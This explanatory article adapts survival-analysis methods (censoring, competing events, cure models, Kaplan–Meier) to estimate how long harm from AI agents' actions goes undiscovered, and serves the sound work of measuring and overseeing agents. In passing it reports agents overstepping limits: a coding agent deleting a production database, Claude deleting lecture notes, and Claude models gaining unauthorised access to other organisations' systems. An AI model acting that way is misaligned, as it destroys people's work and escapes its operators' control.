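# Estimating the time until harm from AI agents' actions is discovered, when other events can end follow-up

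## What is timed when harm from an agent's action is discovered?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks through other software. It edits files, sends messages, moves money and changes records. Some of these actions do harm, and people may take days or months to notice. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, offers ways to estimate that delay. Medical researchers use it for the time until death or relapse, and engineers for the time until a part fails. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI agents, but most of the methods come from these older fields. The methods suit the problem because observation in those fields also often stops before the event has happened.

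In an invented case, an agent cleans up customer records at an electricity supplier. On 3 March it merges the accounts of two customers who share a name, and the first customer's address overwrites the second's. On 20 March, day 17, a bill with the second customer's bank details goes to a stranger's house. On day 60 the second customer phones about a missing bill, and a clerk emails a copy without asking what went wrong. On 2 June, day 91, another clerk compares the accounts, finds the merge in the agent's log and realises what the agent did. The supplier reports the case to a public incident database on 1 September, day 182. Execution, harm, discovery and disclosure fall on four different dates.

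The action is an ordinary one. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit coalition, lists overwriting data among irreversible actions, along with payments and sent messages. Some harm from such actions is noticed without anyone looking for it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, describes a deletion that led to a 30-hour outage at a rental management platform. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion article about banks, Galletti (2026) worries that an unexpected action may be hard to spot in real time and that the trouble can compound while the agent keeps working. The merged accounts are closer to that situation than to the PocketOS deletion.

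### Time zero, the unit and the event

A study of delays must define when timing starts. Epidemiologists call this point time zero, and *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes it as the moment when a subject simultaneously meets the entry criteria, enters a treatment group and begins follow-up. For an agent's action, the natural time zero is execution, when the action takes effect outside the agent's own text. Every executed action has an execution time, whether or not it later proves harmful, and logs usually record it.

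Starting the clock at the harm changes the question to how long a harm goes unnoticed once it exists. In the supplier's case, the answer would be 74 days. Customers could reasonably ask that question, but the supplier learned the date of the harm only by investigating after the discovery. A harm that nobody has found has no known starting date, so it cannot be included in the data, and neither can the many actions that did no harm.

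If the clock started at the public report, somebody would already have discovered the harm, and the clock would time the response instead. Public records do not always show when the harm began. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings. They could date 1,036 of the incidents by when the harm began, but for the other 865 they had to use the date under which a database lists the incident. In the supplier's case, using the database date could put the start of the harm 165 days too late.

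Measuring time from discovery can mislead, as cancer screening shows. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* defines lead time as the amount by which screening brings the date of diagnosis forward. When screening finds a cancer early, the patient seems to live longer after diagnosis, even if they die on the same day they would have without screening. Likewise, a monitor that caught the merged accounts on day 31 would add 60 days to the interval between discovery and, say, a regulator's fine, even if the date of the fine did not change.

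Even with execution as time zero, the rule for including actions can bias the estimate. Suppose the supplier studies only actions that passed a seven-day review without a problem, and counts follow-up from execution. The first week then counts as follow-up, even though any action with harm discovered that week would have been excluded. This immortal time bias makes the reviewed actions look safer than they are.

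The unit of analysis is the executed action. A payment that a safeguard blocked is left out because it had no effect that could cause harm. Actions also come in batches. If one faulty rule leads an agent to merge 400 pairs of accounts, a clerk who finds one pair will probably find the rest the same afternoon. Those 400 discovery times provide little more information than a single one, so standard formulas, which assume that events are independent, will give error margins that are too narrow.

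The event being timed is discovery, the first dated moment at which someone recognises that a given action did harm. The customer's phone call on day 60 does not count, because neither the customer nor the clerk connected the missing bill with the merge. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports, uses a similar condition. It describes a "chain of harm" from a system's deployment to the outcome, and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to what happened.

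The harm must also have occurred. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. For example, researchers showed in 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry classifies this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, so a study of discovery times would leave it out.

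Other work on agents times different events, so its figures can't be used to estimate how long harm goes undiscovered. *AIR* (2026), which presents a system for handling incidents while an agent is still running, measures how long a check takes after a step has triggered a rule. The paper warns against comparing this with dwell time, the security industry's measure of how long a breach goes unnoticed, which often runs from days to months. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents, but it measures time in steps within an episode, and its event is the agent's first "claim", the move that ends the episode.

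### Follow-up that stops early

Follow-up is the period after an action is executed during which a discovery would be recorded. If follow-up stops before any discovery, the action is right-censored, meaning we know only that discovery, if it happens at all, comes after the stopping date. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, lists three ways this happens: the study closes before the event, researchers lose contact with the patient, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. Follow-up of an agent's action can also end when the action is rolled back, an account is closed or a system is retired, and some of these events remove any chance of discovery.

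Let T be the time from execution to discovery and C the time from execution to the end of follow-up. The data contain only the smaller of the two and a marker showing which it was. The merged accounts give T = 91. If the supplier had deleted its logs on day 60 and stopped looking, the record would contain 60 and the marker "no discovery yet".

Two functions describe T. The survival function is S(t) = P(T > t), the probability that an action has had no discovery by time t. The name comes from medicine and can mislead here, since an action that "survives" may have done a great deal of harm that no one has noticed. Its complement, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the discovery curve. The hazard is the rate of discovery at time t among actions without one so far:

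h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

With time in whole days, the hazard h(t) is roughly the share of still-undiscovered actions that are discovered on a given day. The hazard and the survival function S(t) determine each other through S(t) = exp(−∫h(u)du), where the integral runs from 0 to t.

The hazard is useful because analysts can still estimate it when some observations are censored. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) explains that the hazard is a conditional quantity, so it can be estimated at each moment from the subjects still under observation. Censoring can distort a raw percentage. Suppose the supplier's agent made 200 changes, half of them 60 days before the data closed and half 30 days before. The rates below are far higher than anyone should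 expect in practice, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Followed for 60 days | Followed for 30 days | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Discoveries, days 1–30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Discoveries, days 31–60 | 9 | not observable | 9 |
| No discovery when the data closed | 81 | 90 | 171 |

In the older batch, the probability of discovery within 60 days is 19%. An analyst who counts every action without a discovery as harmless gets 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, which is too low because the newer batch has not had its second month. An analyst who drops the 90 newer actions whose follow-up ended without a discovery gets 29 out of 110, or 26.4%, which is too high because the ten newer actions with a discovery are still counted. (Dropping all 171 actions without a discovery would give 100%.) Using hazards gives the right answer from both batches. The hazard is 20 out of 200 in the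 first month and 9 out of 90 in the second, or 10% in each, so the probability of no discovery within 60 days is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the probability of discovery is 19%.

The first mistake is common in published research. For example, reports of side effects in clinical trials often give the proportion of observed events. Beyersmann and colleagues point out that this proportion estimates the probability that an event happens by time t while someone is still watching, P(T ≤ t, T ≤ C), which is smaller than the probability that it happens by time t, P(T ≤ t).

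The calculation with hazards assumes independent censoring, meaning that actions whose follow-up stopped had the same later chance of discovery as those still under follow-up. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* writes this as h(t) = h(t | C > t), where h is the hazard of discovery and C is the censoring time. This is slightly weaker than full statistical independence of C and the discovery time T. For example, if the supplier ends its study as soon as clerks have found 50 harmful actions, the closing date depends on the discovery times, but the hazard of each action still under follow-up is unchanged. Beyersmann and colleagues show that this kind of censoring, familiar from clinical trials, is harmless.

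In the table, the assumption means that the newer batch would have had a second month like the older one's. That could be false if the agent version changed between the two batches. The assumption cannot be checked from the data, because nobody recorded the months in question.

### Why the discovery curve levels off

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so there is no harm from them to discover. For these actions T is infinite, and the discovery curve levels off below 100%, probably far below. In a study of deaths, by contrast, the survival function must eventually reach zero.

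The discovery curve can level off below 100%, as relapse curves do for diseases that never return in some patients. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) gives the usual formula, S(t) = π + (1 − π)Sᵤ(t), where π is the share of subjects who never have the event and Sᵤ(t) is the survival function of the rest. In cancer research π is the share of patients who are cured, but for agents' actions it includes both harmless actions and harmful ones that are never discovered. If 200 of 10,000 actions did harm and staff would eventually discover 150 of those, the discovery curve climbs towards 1.5% and π is 98.5%, made up of 9,800 harmless actions and 50 undiscovered harmful ones. These two groups cannot be told apart from the shape of the curve.

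At any earlier date, the group without a discovery is even more mixed, because it also includes harms that staff have yet to find. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, stress that censoring makes it impossible to tell a subject who will never have the event from one who has not had it yet. The height of the flat part estimates the share of eventual events only if follow-up lasts long enough; otherwise the estimate is too low. Yuen and Musta propose a practical standard that counts follow-up as long enough if less than a small share of eventual events, such as 1%, happen after the study ends. For the supplier, a 1% limit would mean waiting until at least 149 of the 150 discoveries had been made.

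A curve that looks flat is weak evidence that this point has arrived. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 subjects whose hazard rose and fell repeatedly, with lulls around times 2.5 and 6.5. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, the survival curve seemed to settle at around 55%, and formal tests supported both the plateau and the length of follow-up. When they extended follow-up to between times 6 and 7, the same data produced a new plateau at about 25%. Every subject would eventually have had the event. An agent's operator could easily be misled in the same way. If the supplier reconciles its accounts once a year, discoveries will bunch around the reconciliation, and the operator can infer little from several quiet months afterwards about what the next one will uncover.

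### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the agent made 1,000 changes, 40 of which did harm. By day 90, staff had discovered 12 of the 40. Another 10 had done harm, but a routine rollback restored the old records and removed the traces before anyone noticed. The remaining 18 were still in place and unnoticed. Suppose also that without the rollback, staff would have found 5 of those 10 by day 90.

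Under present arrangements, the probability of discovery by day 90 is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Statisticians call this the cumulative incidence, or in cancer research the crude probability. An operator can use it to predict how many harmful actions will come to light, but it would change if those arrangements did. *Cancer outcomes research* gives a medical parallel. If two groups have the same cancer hazard, the one with more deaths from other causes will have fewer deaths from cancer, because people who die of something else cannot go on to die of cancer. Likewise, more rollbacks would mean fewer discoveries, even if people looked for harm just as carefully.

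The net probability is the chance of discovery by day 90 if nothing else had ended follow-up, here 17 in 1,000, or 1.7%. It comes closer to measuring how well staff find harm, but it describes a situation that did not occur, and the 5 in the example was assumed. To estimate it from real data, *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* requires measurements of the common causes of discovery and the events that compete with it. The size of a change to a record would be one such cause if large changes are both easier to notice and more likely to trigger a rollback.

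Researchers disagree about whether the net probability is worth estimating. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, accept that it is often meaningful to imagine a world without censoring, but they regard a world without competing events as frequently impossible or uninformative. Their examples are medical, and nobody can eliminate death as a competing event. The objection is probably weaker for agents, because an operator can switch off automatic rollbacks, at least in a test environment. However, a real system without rollbacks would differ in other ways too.

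In the example, 40 in 1,000 actions, or 4%, did harm, including those whose harm nobody will ever notice. Discovery times alone cannot give this figure, however many there are. If q is the share of actions that did harm and D(t) is the probability that staff have discovered a harmful action by time t, the data show only the product, F(t) = q × D(t), which here is 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012. A supplier could have the same 12 discoveries on the same dates if its agent did harm in 1.2% of its actions and staff found every case, or if the agent did harm in 12% and staff found a tenth of the cases.

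The number of discoveries is therefore a lower bound on the total, provided that staff judged each case correctly, but it gives no upper bound. Collecting more reports of the known cases does not help. Kumar and colleagues observe of their registry that one cannot tell from the overlap between sources how many events nobody disclosed or found. To separate q from D(t), the supplier would need another kind of evidence, such as the results of closely inspecting randomly chosen changes that no customer has complained about.

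## Which endings remove the chance of discovery, and which only stop the record?

Suppose the supplier's follow-up of the merged accounts ends on day 40, before any clerk has looked at them. The IT department might have restored an old copy of the customer table, the second customer might have closed the account, or the supplier's study might have reached its last day. In each case, the data show 40 days without a discovery. After the restoration there may be nothing left to find, but a clerk could still find the merge after the study ends. The analyst therefore needs to know why follow-up ended as well as when.

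Three questions cover most of what matters:

- Does the ending undo the harm?
- Could someone still discover the harm afterwards?
- Is the ending more likely when the action was harmful?

An ending is a competing event if nobody could discover the harm afterwards. Otherwise, it has at most stopped the record, and the analyst can treat it as censoring. The assumption of independent censoring becomes doubtful if harmful actions are more likely than harmless ones to end this way. Whether the ending undid the harm doesn't affect the coding, but is worth checking because a repaired action can easily be mistaken for a harmless one.

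### Rollbacks

A rollback returns files or records to an earlier state. Suppose the IT department restores last month's customer table because a software upgrade failed. The restoration separates the two accounts and brings back the second customer's address, so later bills go to the right house, but a stranger already received a bill on day 17. If the restoration also replaced the agent's log, nobody can trace that bill to the merge, and the rollback is a competing event. If the log is in a different system, a clerk could still make the connection, and the supplier should keep following the action. The upgrade had nothing to do with the merge, so there is little reason to think that harmful actions are more likely than harmless ones to be rolled back this way.

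A rollback often comes after part of the harm is done. Suppose an agent makes a folder of customer documents public on Monday, and a scheduled job resets all permissions on Thursday. Anyone could download the documents during those three days, and the reset does not retrieve the copies. Someone could still discover the harm from the web server's access log for as long as the server keeps it. An analyst would be wrong to code the action as harmless because the permissions are now correct, or to code the reset as a competing event while the log still exists.

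When someone rolls back an agent's changes because of harm, the analyst should code the rollback as a discovery. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others after Anthropic's Claude, assigned to renumber pages, deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the files were later restored through Dropbox, an online storage service. A log of file operations might show only a deletion and a restoration. If the analyst coded the restoration as an ending without discovery, the data would omit a harm that its victim had described in public.

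The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is similar. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the company recovered its data two days later. In the meantime, car rental businesses that used its software had lost access to customer records and bookings. Using the recovery as the date of discovery would give a delay of two days for a failure that had already stopped the service. The date of discovery is when someone recognised what the agent had done. If the records give only the date of the rollback, recognition came somewhere between the deletion and the rollback. This is interval censoring, and there are statistical methods for handling it.

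Some rollbacks fall between a discovery and an unrelated rollback. An engineer may revert an agent's code change because error rates have risen, without knowing whether the change was to blame. Nobody has yet recognised a harm, but the rollback is still related to harm because harmful changes are more likely than harmless ones to raise error rates. The best course is to record the suspicion and keep the action under follow-up until someone has investigated. If the investigation confirms the harm, the harm counts as discovered on the date of confirmation. If nobody investigates and the evidence disappears, the rollback is a competing event that is more likely for harmful actions.

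A coding agent's rollback tool can end follow-up for many edits at once. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the state of the code before each prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files reverts all tracked edits made since the chosen point, so one rewind can end the follow-up of 20 edits when only one of them caused the trouble. The analyst should code a discovery for that edit and, if the rewind leaves no usable trace of the others, a competing event for the remaining 19. The rewind menu has no option for recording why the user is rewinding, so an operator who wants to tell these cases apart must collect the reason separately.

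A rewind also leaves some actions in place. Claude Code does not track files that the agent changed through shell commands, and it usually cannot restore edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Restoring files also does not reverse a payment or an email. A log entry showing that a user rewound a session is therefore weak evidence that a given action was undone, and the analyst should check the file or record itself.

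### Endings that leave the harm in place

After an account closes, the former customer may still notice money missing because of a misdirected bill and write to the supplier, and a clerk can investigate if the supplier has kept the records. In that case closure does not prevent discovery, although it may well stop the supplier from hearing about it. If the supplier erases a customer's records as soon as the account closes, the harm can no longer be traced to the agent, and closure is a competing event. An analyst therefore needs to know how long the platform keeps its logs after closure. A platform that keeps them for 90 days can trace a complaint to an action for 90 days after the account closes.

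Harm is also likely to cause closure. The second customer in the example might leave on day 40 because the bills keep failing to arrive, without learning about the merge. The action then leaves the data early for a reason connected to the harm, so independent censoring fails. If the customer explains why they left and a clerk traces the missing bills to the merge, the analyst should code a discovery on the day the clerk does so.

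A system's retirement is usually less closely connected to any one action, because it often follows a schedule. Under its *Model deprecations* schedule, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic notified developers about Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and set its retirement for 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. A date that applies to every customer of a platform is unlikely to depend on whether one customer's records contain a bad merge. But if a business withdraws its own agent after a run of complaints, harmful actions have brought the date forward.

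Retirement stops a model from taking new actions, but the payments it made and the files it edited remain, and the operator can keep looking for harm. If the operator closed its review on the retirement date, an action from the day of the retirement notice would get 60 days of follow-up and an action from the last day would get almost none. That may be far too short. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. One went undetected for months.

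But retirement can make discovery harder, because an investigator can no longer give the old model the same task to see whether it repeats the mistake. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement, and has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. This helps an outside investigator only if Anthropic makes the model available again, which it says it hopes to do at some point.

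When logs expire, the harm remains but one way of finding it disappears. A customer may still notice a wrong address, but without the log a clerk may blame a typing error. As with the phone call on day 60, this doesn't count as a discovery because nobody has traced the error to the agent. Expiry is a competing event if the log was the only link between the harm and the agent. If a backup or a second system preserves that link, expiry makes discovery less likely but still possible, and follow-up should continue.

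Fixed retention periods create a further problem. If every log expires exactly 30 days after execution and there is no other way to trace a harm to the agent, the probability of discovery under present arrangements stays flat after day 30, as it should. The net probability, which supposes that the logs had survived, cannot be estimated beyond day 30 without assumptions about the later hazard, because no actions remain under observation.

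The start of the retention period also matters. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, though users can lengthen this period. A snapshot from the first day of a ten-day session could therefore last about 40 days, unless newer checkpoints displace it, because the program keeps snapshots for only the latest 100 checkpoints. An analyst who assumed 30 days from execution for every edit would get some of the endings wrong.

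Later work can also overwrite an action. In the example, the second customer might log in on day 40 and re-enter the correct address. This repairs the address and may leave no visible sign of the merge, but the misdirected bill has already gone out. If the system keeps old versions, someone comparing them could still find the error; otherwise the overwriting is a competing event. Like account closure, overwriting may well depend on harm. People rewrite things that do not work properly, often without asking who or what broke them, so an overwritten action is probably more likely to have been harmful than an untouched one.

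The planned end of a study only stops the record. It doesn't undo or prevent anything, and if the analyst chose the date in advance, the date cannot depend on what any single action did.

### The recommended coding

How an ending should be coded can depend on the quantity being estimated. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* treats a competing event as censoring if the aim is to estimate an effect with competing events removed, but not if the aim is to estimate the total effect, with those events occurring as they do. For an agent's actions, the first aim corresponds to the net probability and the second to the cumulative incidence. The table also includes the share of actions that did harm, which can't be estimated from discovery times alone.

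| Ending | Cumulative incidence of discovery | Net probability of discovery | Share of actions that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback for an unrelated reason, traces gone | Competing event | Censored at the rollback | Unknown; inspect a backup from before the rollback |
| Rollback because someone found harm | Discovery, dated when someone recognised the harm | Discovery, same date | Harmful |
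| Account closure, records kept | Keep following; censored when the operator stops looking | Same | Unknown; inspect a sample of closed accounts |
| Account closure, records erased | Competing event | Censored at the closure | Unknown; inspect a sample before erasure |
| System retirement, records kept | Keep following; censored when the operator stops looking | Same | Unknown; inspect a sample as for a running system |
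| Expiry of the only log | Competing event | Censored at expiry; no estimate beyond a fixed expiry date | Unknown; inspect a sample before expiry |
| Overwriting by later work, traces gone | Competing event | Censored at the overwriting | Unknown; inspect any outside copies |
| Planned end of the study | Censored | Censored | Unknown; inspect a sample at the end |

If enough evidence survives a rollback or overwrite to discover the harm later, the operator should keep following the action, as it would after an account closes. When several endings affect one action, the operator should code the action by the first ending that removes the chance of discovery. For example, if an account closes on day 40 and its records expire on day 130, the competing event happens on day 130, provided the operator kept looking until then.

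"Censored" in the table is the code to enter, not a guarantee that the censoring is independent. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for unrelated rollbacks, perhaps after adjusting for the size of the change, but it needs evidence for closed accounts. As the last column shows, an uninspected action can't be counted as harmless, however its follow-up ended.

Some researchers also count certain events that only stop the record as competing events. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, examined 186 types of side effect in 17 clinical trials. They counted an event as competing if it was part of the patient's disease or treatment and prevented either a side effect or the recording of one. Stopping the drug early qualified because it can end the recording of side effects even though the patient may still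 have them. When they counted only deaths as competing, the estimated probabilities of side effects were 17% higher on average.

Their wider definition suits a trial meant to measure how many side effects occur while patients are on treatment and under observation. If the supplier used it and counted every account closure as a competing event, it would estimate the share of actions for which the supplier will record a discovery while the account is open. That estimate would help the supplier plan its complaints desk, but it would be a poor choice for a regulator or for customers because it would leave out harm that former customers discover later.

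### When discovery can follow an ending

If the supplier keeps records after an account closes but an analyst stops follow-up at closure, it may be wrong to code closure as either a competing event or independent censoring. The first assumes that nobody will discover harm in a closed account, and the second assumes that people will discover it at the same rate as in open accounts. The actual rate could be between zero and the open-account rate, or higher.

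Medical statisticians have a model for endings that other events can follow. In Dineva, Kuss and Hoyer (2026), *A New Parametric Accelerated Failure Time Model for Semi‐Competing Risks Data*, disease and death are semi-competing events because a patient can fall ill and then die, but cannot die and then fall ill. Closure and discovery can be modelled the same way, with closure in place of disease and discovery in place of death. A discovery can follow a closure, but a closure after discovery no longer matters because the delay is already known. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, which studied repeated hip fractures in 34,491 people, points out that ordinary competing-risks models cannot handle a competing event that other events may follow, so it uses an illness–death model.

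The basic illness-death model has three states, which Gorfine, Cook and colleagues (2026) number 0 for healthy, 1 for ill and 2 for dead in *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes*. A person can go from 0 to 2 directly or through 1. For an agent's action, state 0 is an open account with no discovery yet, state 1 is a closed account with no discovery yet, and state 2 is discovery. Let λ₀₂(t) be the rate of discovery in open accounts at time t after execution, and λ₁₂(t) the rate in closed ones. If λ₁₂(t) is zero, closure prevents discovery and is a competing event. If λ₁₂(t) equals λ₀₂(t), an analyst can end follow-up at closure and treat it as independent censoring.

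An invented example shows how much this can matter. An agent takes 1,000 actions, and staff discover harm from 50 of them in the first month. At the end of that month, the customers affected by another 200 close their accounts. In the second month, staff discover harm from 10% of the 750 that remain open and undiscovered, or 75 actions. The answer for the two months depends on what happens in the closed accounts. (As before, the rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic easy.)

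| Rate of discovery in closed accounts, second month | Discoveries in closed accounts | Probability of discovery within two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as for a competing event | 0 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 10 | 13.5% |
| 10%, as for independent censoring | 20 | 14.5% |
| 20% | 40 | 16.5% |

If the supplier keeps records and continues to investigate complaints from former customers, it can count these discoveries and need not assume a rate. The case in the last row is possible if harm drives customers away and they find out the cause soon afterwards.

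Gorfine and colleagues also describe a four-state version, which separates deaths after illness from deaths without it. They use a trial of 929 patients with colon cancer, of whom 452 died, 414 of them after the cancer came back. Researchers who stopped following patients at the first recurrence would have seen only the other 38 deaths. The four-state version would let the supplier separate discoveries made before closure from those made after it. In the second row of the table, the retained records led to 10 of the 135 discoveries, and the supplier could weigh that number against the cost of keeping the records.

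The rate of discovery may also depend on how long ago the account closed. If the supplier erases records 90 days after closure, λ₁₂ falls to zero at that point, however old the action is. Gorfine and colleagues call a model semi-Markov when its rates depend on how long the subject has been in its current state. The supplier would therefore need the dates of execution and closure for every action.

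The model does not help if nobody hears of discoveries in closed accounts. In *A semi-competing risks model for data with interval-censoring and informative observation*, Barrett, Siannis and Farewell (2010) faced a similar gap in a British study of ageing. They analysed data on 2,452 older people in Newcastle to find out how many became cognitively impaired. They counted 184 changes from healthy to impaired, but 724 people left the study while apparently healthy. National records still supplied dates of death for those who had left, but researchers no longer tested their cognition.

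The model fitted the data better when the rates of death and impairment could change after people left (p = 0.003), which is evidence that dropping out was not independent of health. But Barrett and colleagues could not estimate from the data how quickly people became impaired after leaving, so they had to choose a value for k, the parameter that describes how much the rate of impairment changes after dropout compared with the rate of death. They tried 0.5, 1 and 2. The estimated effects of age and sex barely changed, but the estimated share of people who became impaired over time was sensitive to the choice, especially among women.

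An operator who loses contact with former customers can do something similar and report the result for several assumed rates, as in the table above. Contacting a random sample of them and inspecting their account records would be better. Even a small sample would provide some evidence about λ₁₂, which data from open accounts cannot provide.

### Stating in advance how each ending counts

Drug trial statisticians face many of the same choices, because patients switch treatments, stop taking them or die. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) is the European edition of a guideline adopted in 2019 by ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies. It requires researchers to define what they want to estimate, the estimand, before they design the trial. They must also say how they will handle intercurrent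 events, which occur after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. For an agent's action, rollback, account closure and overwriting would all be intercurrent events. The planned end of a study would not, because the guideline treats administrative censoring as a missing-data problem.

The guideline describes five strategies, and researchers may use different ones for different events. Under the treatment policy strategy, they use the outcome whether or not the event occurred. The supplier would keep following a merge after the account closed and count a discovery whenever it came. This is generally impossible for a terminal event such as death, because there is nothing left to measure, and it would also be impossible for a rollback that destroyed every trace.

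A hypothetical strategy asks what would have happened without the event, and for discoveries it gives the net probability. The guideline requires a clear scenario. "If the patient does not take additional medication", for example, could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. "If nobody had rolled the change back" is just as unclear, because it could mean that the supplier had switched off rollbacks or that the upgrade had succeeded. According to the guideline, there is also probably little value in asking how patients would have done if they had continued with a drug that they stopped because of adverse reactions. An operator would likewise learn little from imagining that staff had recognised a harmful change and left it in place.

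A composite strategy makes the intercurrent event part of the outcome. For example, a trial may count patients who stop a drug because of toxicity as treatment failures. Similarly, an operator could measure the time until a discovery or a rollback, whichever comes first. This would measure how long the agent's changes stay in place, which could be useful for estimating wasted work. It would be a bad measure of harm if most rollbacks came from failed upgrades.

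The while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happens before the intercurrent event. For agents' actions, it counts discoveries made before a rollback or another competing event, so it comes closest to the cumulative incidence. Under the guideline, researchers should usually also report when the intercurrent event occurs, and take particular care when that timing differs between treatments. An operator who publishes a discovery curve should therefore also publish one for rollbacks.

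A principal stratum strategy restricts the analysis to subjects who would, or would not, have the event. In a comparison of two safeguards, these might be the actions that staff would leave in place under either one. The operator cannot identify these actions directly, because each action ran under only one safeguard. Selecting the actions that actually stayed in place does not solve this problem, because the two safeguards may leave different kinds of action in place.

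All of this depends on recording why follow-up ended. The guideline notes that "loss to follow-up" may sometimes be more accurately described as stopping treatment because it did not work. An operator's records could have the same fault if "account closed" covers both a customer who moved house and one who left after three missing bills. A field for the reason is easy to fill in when the account closes and much harder a year later.

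The guideline has not ended the disagreements about competing events. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, asked ICH for clarification on behalf of a working group on estimands. They report strong and often opposing views about which strategy to use, within trial teams and in discussions with regulators. They also describe a dispute about mishandled laboratory samples. Some people call the mishandling an intercurrent event, while others say the result existed and is simply missing.

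Expired logs could cause the same dispute. An operator who wants to predict how many harms will be discovered under the current retention policy should count log expiry as a competing event when it removes the last evidence linking the harm to the agent. A researcher who wants to know how much harm the agent did should treat the lost logs as missing data, and would do better to inspect a random sample of actions before the logs expire.

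## How are the Kaplan–Meier estimate and the cumulative incidence calculated?

Suppose the supplier follows 100 of its agent's changes, each from the day of execution. Clerks discover harm from some of them. The IT department rolls back others after failed upgrades and leaves no trace of them, so a rollback is a competing event. The rest have had neither event when the supplier closes its data, so they are censored, with shorter follow-up for newer changes. To keep the arithmetic easy, the invented events fall on only three days and, as before, are unrealistically common.

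| Day after execution | At risk just before | Discoveries | Rollbacks | Censored | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| 45 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An action is at risk on a given day if it is still under follow-up and has had neither a discovery nor a rollback. By day 60, clerks have discovered harm from 19 of the 100 changes, a raw share of 19%. This share is too low, as in the earlier example of two batches, because follow-up of 25 changes stopped before day 60. The Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimators adjust for those 25 changes in the same way, but they treat the 46 rollbacks differently.

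### The Kaplan–Meier product

An action that goes 60 days without a discovery must first go 10 days without one, and then 30. With T as the time from execution to discovery, and discoveries only on days 10, 30 and 60,

P(T > 60) = P(T > 10) × P(T > 30 | T > 10) × P(T > 60 | T > 30).

The supplier can estimate each factor from the actions at risk on a single day. It has complete information for the first factor about the ten changes censored on day 20, so they count toward that factor but not the other two. If censoring is independent, the remaining changes can represent the censored ones in those two factors.

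Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the days with at least one discovery or rollback, in order. Let nⱼ be the number of actions at risk just before day tⱼ, and dⱼ the number of discoveries on that day. The fraction dⱼ/nⱼ estimates the hazard of discovery on day tⱼ, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still without a discovery is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ),

where the product runs over every tⱼ up to and including t. In the table, S(60) = 90/100 × 45/50 × 16/20 = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. One minus this is 35.2%. The calculation treats a rolled-back change exactly like one whose follow-up stopped because the data closed.

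In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, Kaplan and Meier (1958) called this method the product-limit estimate and traced the idea to a 1912 paper by Böhmer. They showed that, of all possible survival curves, whatever their shape, this one makes the observed data most likely. The estimate changes only on days with a discovery, so its graph is a series of steps. If no follow-up ends early, the factors cancel and the result is the share of actions without a discovery.

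Kaplan and Meier also describe a simpler estimate that uses only the items whose planned observation was long enough. In their example, 100 items start the test at the beginning of one year, 1,000 more start a year later, and the test ends after the second year. Fifteen of the first 100 last two years, so the simpler estimate of two-year survival is 15%. The product method also uses the newer items. Of all 1,100 items, 280 last one year, and of the 30 older items that begin a second year, 15 finish it, so the estimate is 280/1,100 × 15/30, or 12.7%.

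The simpler estimate discards data, but it is unbiased, and an operator can often use it as a check. The operator selects the actions executed at least 60 days before the data closed and calculates the share with a discovery by day 60. This share estimates the cumulative incidence, provided nothing except the closing date censors these actions. The operator must select by date alone, because dropping only the newer actions without a discovery would distort the result, as it did with the two batches.

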